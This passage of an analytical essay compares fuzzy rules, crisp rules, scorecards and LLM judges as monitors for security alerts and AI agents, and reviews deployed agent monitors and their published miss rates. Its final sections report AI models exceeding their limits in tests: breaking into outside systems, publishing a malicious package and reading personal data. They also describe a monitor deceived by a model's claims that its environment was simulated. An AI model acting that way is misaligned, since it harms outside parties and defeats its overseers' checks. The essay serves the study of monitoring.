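A designer can avoid this by using only the best-matching rule. Fuzzy classifiers usually work this way, according to *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules* (2026), which notes that a decision based on several rules is harder to interpret. But Kuncheva showed that such a classifier is equivalent to a crisp lookup table if its rules cover every combination of terms. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) uses this equivalence to translate fuzzy classifiers into crisp rules and compare the complexity of the results. By that measure, a plant classifier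 that picks the best rule needs only a four-cell table.

A system can also show people the fuzzy result before converting it to a number. Alonso and colleagues recommend defuzzifying only when strictly necessary and when nobody has to interpret the output. For session B, "medium 0.9, high 0.1, low 0.1" is more informative than 0.50, and it would have exposed the deleted rule.

### What tuning does to the words

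Until about 1990, experts wrote most fuzzy rules by hand. According to Alonso and colleagues, researchers then began to learn rules from data, which made the systems more accurate but often very hard to read. Researchers later looked for a compromise, since a system with a small rule base is usually somewhat less accurate. *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems* calls "misleading" the widespread belief that fuzzy systems are interpretable however people design them.

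*From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) calls the interpretability of such systems a "myth". It points out that advocates assume rules are easier to understand than formulas. An accurate model usually needs many rules that interact, and tuning fits the membership functions to the data without regard to what the words mean. Showing readers every curve may overload them, but showing only the words hides what tuning has changed.

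One index measures how far tuning has changed the terms. It compares each membership function's position, shape and area with the original and takes the geometric mean of the three results. If these are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the index is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.55, lower than the ordinary average of 0.67, because one badly distorted property reduces a geometric mean more. But the index measures only change from the original functions, so an untuned system would get a perfect result even if operators never used "raised" the way the designer did.

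### Tests on people

Few researchers have tested fuzzy rules on people, and the available studies mostly measure opinions. In *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems*, Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2019) report what they describe as the first user study of how interpretable and complex fuzzy system designs are. They asked 25 people at a fuzzy systems conference to rank three designs for identifying iris flowers from four measurements. One design had a single rule table. The other two split the table into smaller ones, arranged in parallel or in a chain. Each design had a version with two terms per input and another with three.

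| Design | Rules | Ranked most interpretable | Ranked least complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single table, two terms | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| Parallel, two terms | 12 | 19 | 10 |
| Chain, two terms | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Single table, three terms | 81 | 5 | 10 |
| Parallel, three terms | 27 | 18 | 10 |
| Chain, three terms | 27 | 4 | 10 |

(Some columns add up to more than 25, apparently because of ties.)

The parallel design and the chain have the same number of rules, yet 19 people ranked the parallel design as most interpretable and only two chose the chain. Rule count, the most common measure of interpretability, therefore misses something that matters even to specialists. But the participants never had to predict an output or find a faulty rule, and operators without training in fuzzy systems might have ranked the designs differently.

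*Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* concluded, from the wide variation in answers to a web poll, that a single numerical index would not be enough to measure interpretability. *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases* (Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues, 2025) tested several published criteria on users. Meeting some of them made rules significantly easier to interpret, while others mattered less than expected. Researchers have also developed diagrams that show which fuzzy rules fire together, but *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) noted that nobody had evaluated them with users.

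The evidence on crisp rules and linear models is somewhat better. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), participants used an interactive display of 20 crisp rules, each with one to three conditions, to answer questions about a neural network that predicts diabetes. They completed 12 tasks, averaging about 74 seconds each. People can evidently work with a list of that length, but the rules only approximated the network, and the study does not show whether fuzzy rules would take more or less time.

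In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested separately whether people could predict a model's output and whether they could spot its mistakes. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features, and only some participants could see the model's weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing a model's large mistakes, apparently because there was too much information to take in. If the same holds for threat scores, showing analysts every rule and membership function could make errors harder to spot.

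A direct test of fuzzy rules would give operators the same monitor written as fuzzy rules, crisp rules and a scorecard. The operators would predict the scores of new cases, then look for a mistake the researchers had planted.

### What security analysts need

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that review an organization's alerts. Fourteen agreed that their tools often raise false alarms. The researchers also interviewed 21 practitioners at seven centres and found that most of these alarms were "benign triggers", in which the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale triggered a database attack alarm because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

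Alahmadi and colleagues derived five properties of a useful alarm from the interviews. It should be reliable and explainable, support the analyst's reasoning, include context and adapt to the organization. Analysts complained about commercial products that hide their rules and offer a one-sentence description. They had more respect for alarms from rules they had written for their own network.

Open rules would help with explanation and adaptation whether they are fuzzy or crisp, but wording alone doesn't supply context. One analyst learned to check customers' working hours after a lack of Friday traffic turned out to be normal for a company somewhere like Dubai. A fuzzy monitor would make the same mistake unless its designer had included working hours as an input.

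Analysts can also reach the right decision without being able to explain it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six sets of real alarms from the analysts' own centre, along with their usual tools. The analysts correctly judged whether the threat was real in 60 of 72 decisions but gave a valid reason for only 22 of those 60. In one case, where a firewall rule for software developers had set off harmless alarms, eleven analysts recognized that there was no threat but only one explained why.

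Many analysts said information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the database of the organization's devices. They did best on a scheduled security scan, which they could identify by looking up the machine that ran it. A monitor could help by showing such facts next to the alarm. A list of membership grades might not help much. It would give explanations such as "the threat is high because the call rate is high," which are only slightly better than the ones Moosmann and colleagues rejected for merely repeating the alarm's name.

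Whether explanations improve decisions is harder to say. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students review simulated alerts with an AI system's recommendation. Each person saw four alerts with each style of explanation:

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
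| Short text | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Combination | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

A bare confidence level, the style closest to showing a threat score alone, gave the worst results. Explaining what would change the verdict worked better but took more effort. The study had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the four styles is better than no explanation. Each style was also tested on only 96 decisions.

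A fuzzy scorer can easily show what would change its verdict. For example, the upload in session A would have scored 0.47 instead of 0.54 if the destination had been as familiar as the build server. Any monitor that can quickly recalculate its score can do the same.

Explanations also take time to read. According to the University at Buffalo School of Management's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, 32 interviews with security professionals suggest that AI tools reduce the number of alerts but add the work of interpreting explanations and confidence scores. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that explanations are most useful when built into the tools analysts already use.

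### Scorecards and logistic regression

Fuzzy rules can be inspected, but so can simpler scoring methods, some of which are easier to check. Yet people who recommend fuzzy rules for their readability often compare them with opaque machine learning. Moran, for example, contrasts the "inherent interpretability" of fuzzy logic with learned methods that analysts can't easily explain.

A scorecard gives points for each fact and adds them up. For the agent, the total could be sensitivity plus unfamiliarity, which gives 12 for session A and 10 for session B. An alarm above 10 is the crisp equivalent of the fuzzy cut-off at 0.50. An operator can add the points mentally, whereas the fuzzy score requires finding the centre of an outline. Corrections are also predictable, because subtracting four points for the company's own servers lowers the total of every session that uses them by exactly four.

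An analyst can check a logistic regression in a similar way. Suppose its weighted sum is −8 + 0.5 × sensitivity + 0.5 × unfamiliarity. Session A gets −2, or a probability of about 12%, and session B gets −3, or about 5%. Each extra point of sensitivity multiplies the odds of an attack by e^0.5, or about 1.65, however unfamiliar the destination is. The analyst can see exactly how much each input contributed to the sum. Converting the sum to a probability is harder to do mentally, but rounding the weights turns the model into a scorecard.

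Fuzzy rules have an advantage when facts matter only in combination. Changing one rule lowered session B's score without affecting session A's. A scorecard needs an extra line for such a combination, and a regression needs a term that multiplies the two inputs, which is harder to interpret. The scorecard is probably still the easiest to check when there are only one or two such combinations. Worded rules may be clearer when there are a dozen, but I know of no study that tested this.

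### Reasons written by an LLM judge

An LLM judge can explain its verdict in ordinary language. For session C, it could cite the user's request to send the contact list, which the fuzzy scorer's explanation would leave out.

However, the judge's explanation may not describe what led to the verdict. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025 and were answering test questions, so the rates may differ for current models that judge agents' actions.

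An organization can run a similar check on its own judge. If the judge's stated reason for blocking an upload is that the address was unfamiliar, staff can change the log to show a familiar address and run the judge again. If it still blocks the upload, the stated reason was not necessary for the verdict, though it may have been one of several sufficient reasons.

A fuzzy scorer doesn't need this check, because the rule strengths in its explanation are the numbers that produced the score. The same is true of a scorecard's points and a regression's weighted inputs. These explanations describe the calculation accurately, even when it leaves out the most important fact.

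Readers may not notice when a written explanation is wrong. In Rajhans's study, participants read the short texts quickly and sometimes accepted them uncritically, and novices tended to trust them too much. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes a system in which a language model explains low-level network events. Analysts rated its explanations more accurate and useful than a baseline model's, but such ratings can't show whether an explanation matches how a verdict was reached.

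### Rules without labelled attacks

The best argument for fuzzy rules is that experts can write them before anyone has recorded an attack, whereas a logistic regression needs labelled examples to set its weights. Colleagues can also challenge a rule they disagree with. Alonso and colleagues similarly argue that experts can compare each rule with what they already know, add or change rules, and notice contradictions.

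*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) also describes fuzzy systems as easier to understand than other rule-based models because they use words, but warns that rules with many conditions become hard to interpret. The six threshold rules by Linda and colleagues are short enough for anyone who runs the network to review.

Experts can also write crisp rules and scorecards without labelled attacks, so this is an advantage of fuzzy rules only over methods that learn from examples. Experts who agree on a rule's wording may still disagree on the numbers. Two engineers may both accept "if the latency is raised, then the threat is medium" while one takes "raised" to mean 80 milliseconds and the other 200. A team can find such disagreements by having each member grade the same ten readings before discussing the rules.

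## What deployed monitoring systems use

Many security operations centres monitor their networks with crisp rules, often running them on Suricata, an open-source engine that searches traffic for known signs of attack. Some centres write their own rules, and many also use free or commercial collections.

### How engineers write crisp rules

Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026), in *How It's Made*, ran workshops in which 60 people, mostly master's students in cybersecurity, wrote Suricata rules. Three experts from a commercial operations centre did the same tasks. Participants could test a rule as often as they liked, but only against the oldest recording of each attack and one recording of harmless traffic. The researchers then scored the rules on further recordings, including newer and better disguised versions of the attacks. After an easy warm-up, there were three tasks:

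| Attack to detect | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| A web server reveals its configuration | 88% | 51% |
| A link in a spam email downloads malware | 96% | 37% |
| Malware contacts its operator over an encrypted connection | 94% | 52% |

The rules missed about half or more of the attacks but raised few false alarms. The precision figures are somewhat inflated because a rule that never fires counts as perfectly precise.

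In the first task, attackers can learn a server's settings from a page that the PHP function phpinfo generates. The weaker of two rules for this task searches for "/phpinfo." in the visitor's request. It raises a false alarm when the server refuses the request, and it misses the attack when the visitor encodes the address or the page has another name. The better rule searches for "phpinfo" in the title of the page the server returns, so it fires only when the leak succeeds. It made no errors on the recordings.

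Graded matching would not have fixed the weaker rule, because a request for a page called "status.php" doesn't resemble "/phpinfo." to any useful degree. The better rule is also crisp, but it checks something the attacker can't easily change.

Experience made little difference. The experts detected 65% of attacks across all four tasks, compared with 59% for the other participants, and Teuwen and colleagues found no significant link between participants' prior knowledge and the quality of their rules. Once a rule passed the visible tests, more work on it didn't reliably improve its results on the hidden ones. These results weaken the argument that experts can write good fuzzy rules without recorded attacks. Rule writers who had one example of an attack missed many of its variants, and there is no obvious reason fuzzy terms would help them foresee more.

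### Layers of monitoring for AI agents

Google Cloud offers two monitoring services for agents that run on its platform. Its *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists more than 40 detectors, all in preview. Most make crisp checks, such as whether the agent's environment has started a known attack tool or contacted an address on a list of unsafe sites. Two others use machine learning to recognize malicious scripts.

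Several of these detectors have a default severity. An agent that scans a network for open ports gets a "low" finding, and one that copies a database table outside the organization gets a "high" one. This lets staff sort alerts without a graded score, but a scan of ten machines and a scan of ten thousand get the same label. A graded score could distinguish the two scans, as could a second crisp rule with a higher limit.

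The other service, which customers must apply to use, examines whole sessions in three layers. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical and small machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A second layer reasons about those sessions and gives a verdict with a written explanation, which suggests that it uses a language model. The third examines individual tool calls and their arguments. The service works from logs, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop an action before it happens.

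In *Secure agent tool usage*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends controls that act before a tool runs. A gateway checks every tool call against written policies and refuses any call that no policy allows. A policy can depend on who the agent is acting for and on the call's arguments. For example, it might let a support agent issue refunds of up to $100. The check happens outside the language model, so hidden instructions in a web page can't bypass it. High-risk changes also require a person's approval, and rate limits contain an agent stuck in a loop. AWS places default-deny policies at the fourth of five maturity levels, so many customers may not have them yet.

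AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests grading each agent's behaviour against its own baseline, because generic limits cause false alarms or missed detections. For example, a customer-support agent's baseline might track outgoing email, and a coding agent's might track commands executed. The software learns a normal range for each measurement and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it. Above a chosen severity, an automatic procedure saves the agent's memory and open sessions as evidence, then revokes its credentials and warns the systems that depend on it. AWS also recommends routing anomalies by kind, with automated investigation for performance problems, human review for odd behaviour and immediate escalation for security matters.

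Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a monitor called auto mode that decides which actions may run without the user's approval. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes crisp rules that allow edits inside the project folder and the use of harmless tools, such as file searches. A language model judges everything else in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same evidence more carefully and can overrule it.

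| System | Crisp | Graded | Model-based | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | attack tools, unsafe addresses, data exports | unusual sessions | malicious scripts, review of flagged sessions | none given |
| AWS | policies on tool calls, rate limits | baselines, quality scores | probably the quality scores | none given |
| Anthropic | tools and edits that are always allowed | none described | all other actions | given |

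All of these monitors depend on what the logs contain. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* advises organizations to record these three kinds of information, but it doesn't specify individual fields and refers readers to government guidance and commercial tools. Designers therefore still have to choose the fields themselves, such as the sensitivity of each file and the destination of each upload. The prompt chain may be the most valuable of the three, because in the worked example the user's request distinguishes session C from the attack in session A.

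### The place of fuzzy inference

None of these companies mentions fuzzy inference in its description of agent monitoring. The fuzzy monitors by Holmes and colleagues and by the Idaho group ran on testbeds. Other fuzzy monitors may be in commercial use, since even the analysts who rely on security products cannot see the rules in some of them.

The companies don't explain why they chose methods other than fuzzy inference, but AWS argues that fixed limits aren't enough, because static rules designed for human activity can't keep up with agents and gradual drift may never cross any single limit. Both points also apply to fuzzy rules with fixed membership functions. A learned band, by contrast, adjusts itself and doesn't need an expert to draw curves for each agent.

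Fuzzy monitors probably also face a practical obstacle on networks, because a centre that adopts one has to write its own rules, whereas Suricata users can draw on thousands written by others.

### Published error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls, on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

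| Version | Harmless calls blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Each stage gives only a yes or no, but together they route cases much as a graded score with two cut-offs would. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to "clean up" proposed code as permission to overwrite the project's history. A fuzzy rule would need consent as an input, and measuring consent would be as hard as judging it was for the model.

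The monitor missed about nine of only 52 oversteps, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Results can be far worse on other cases. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested auto mode on 253 actions and found that it missed 81% of the dangerous ones and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. The test scenarios varied in how precisely the user had described the task and how much damage a mistake could do.

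Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that later changes to the monitor cut its miss rate from 12% to 7% on attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The improvement came mainly from giving the model more facts, such as whether the code's destination is public or private. Each fact is crisp, and a simple rule could use it too.

In a test described in the same article, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one of their approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked it in 89% of cases. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, if a monitor sends many medium-scoring cases to one person for confirmation, that person's judgement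 may add little.

### Claude models on the open internet

In 2026, four Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each was supposed to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents in September, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives further details of the first three to become known.

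| Model | Route to the internet | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | login details found during the exercise | published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store of Python software, which 15 outside machines installed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | direct connection from the test machine | copied and changed the user records of a real company |
| Internal research model | through its target machines | scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's system |
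| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | an open path out of the test network | took control of an outsider's machine and read personal data |

A crisp firewall rule that allowed connections only to the exercise's own machines and to the service that runs the model would very probably have prevented all four incidents, because the attacks could not have reached their victims. Anthropic also believes proper isolation would have prevented them. The operators had intended to have such a rule, but neither Anthropic nor its testing partner noticed that it wasn't in force.

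The rule would have had to cover the whole test network, because the internal research model went out through its targets, and a filter that checked only the model's own machine would have found only permitted connections. The rule would also have had to list exact addresses. A rule based on names could have let Opus 4.7's traffic through, because the company it attacked had nearly the same name as the fictional one. A rule that allowed the whole range of addresses would have permitted the research model's attack on a neighbour of its original target on the network.

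An alarm that didn't block actions would have left time for someone to step in with Mythos 5, which reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package more than 1,300 actions later. It would have helped less with Opus 4.7, which began downloading users' email addresses about 25 actions after it found the real company.

The rule is this simple only because the tests needed no internet access. A company's coding agents may download software from PyPI every day, so a list of allowed destinations would include PyPI and miss the upload. The two-input fuzzy scorer from the worked example would also miss it, giving it the lowest possible score, 0.17, because a package of the agent's own code contains no sensitive data and PyPI is a familiar address. A crisp rule that allows downloads from PyPI but requires approval for uploads would catch it.

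Searching transcripts for internet addresses is also much less precise than checking connections. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. The search reduced the number of transcripts to review by 98%, but it still flagged far too many to be useful as an alarm on its own.

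Anthropic also tested how two of its model-based monitors would have judged the first three incidents:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Later review of transcripts, actions flagged | about 1% | about 50% | only where the model acknowledged harm |

The review missed nearly everything Mythos 5 did because the monitor accepted the model's repeated claims that its surroundings were simulated. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. A firewall doesn't read the model's reasoning, so such claims can't change what it blocks.

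Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks testers to block internet access by default, verify the block before each test, and run a rule-based or model-based monitor that can end the test. It also mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorized actions online. A complete block would have made that test impossible. The article doesn't list the sites involved, so it is unclear whether limiting access to approved sites would have prevented those actions.

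Outsiders also can't tell from the published record whether a fuzzy score would have raised a useful alarm. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident but no comparable set of harmless runs, so nobody outside the company can count the false alarms a given cut-off would have caused.

### Missing failures

Most of the figures in this section come from the company that sells the product, and companies choose which results to publish. Anthropic published an unflattering 17% miss rate, but for the new monitor that blocks escapes from test environments, it says only that the monitor catches these behaviours "reliably". Anthropic tested that monitor on the incidents that prompted its development, which is an easier test than new attacks.

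Missed attacks are also hard to count. The 52 oversteps in the auto mode test were all actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The sample excludes actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to detect.

The Claude incidents went unnoticed for weeks or months. Anthropic found the first three only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions. Anthropic missed the January Opus 4.6 incident in that review and discovered it in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation.
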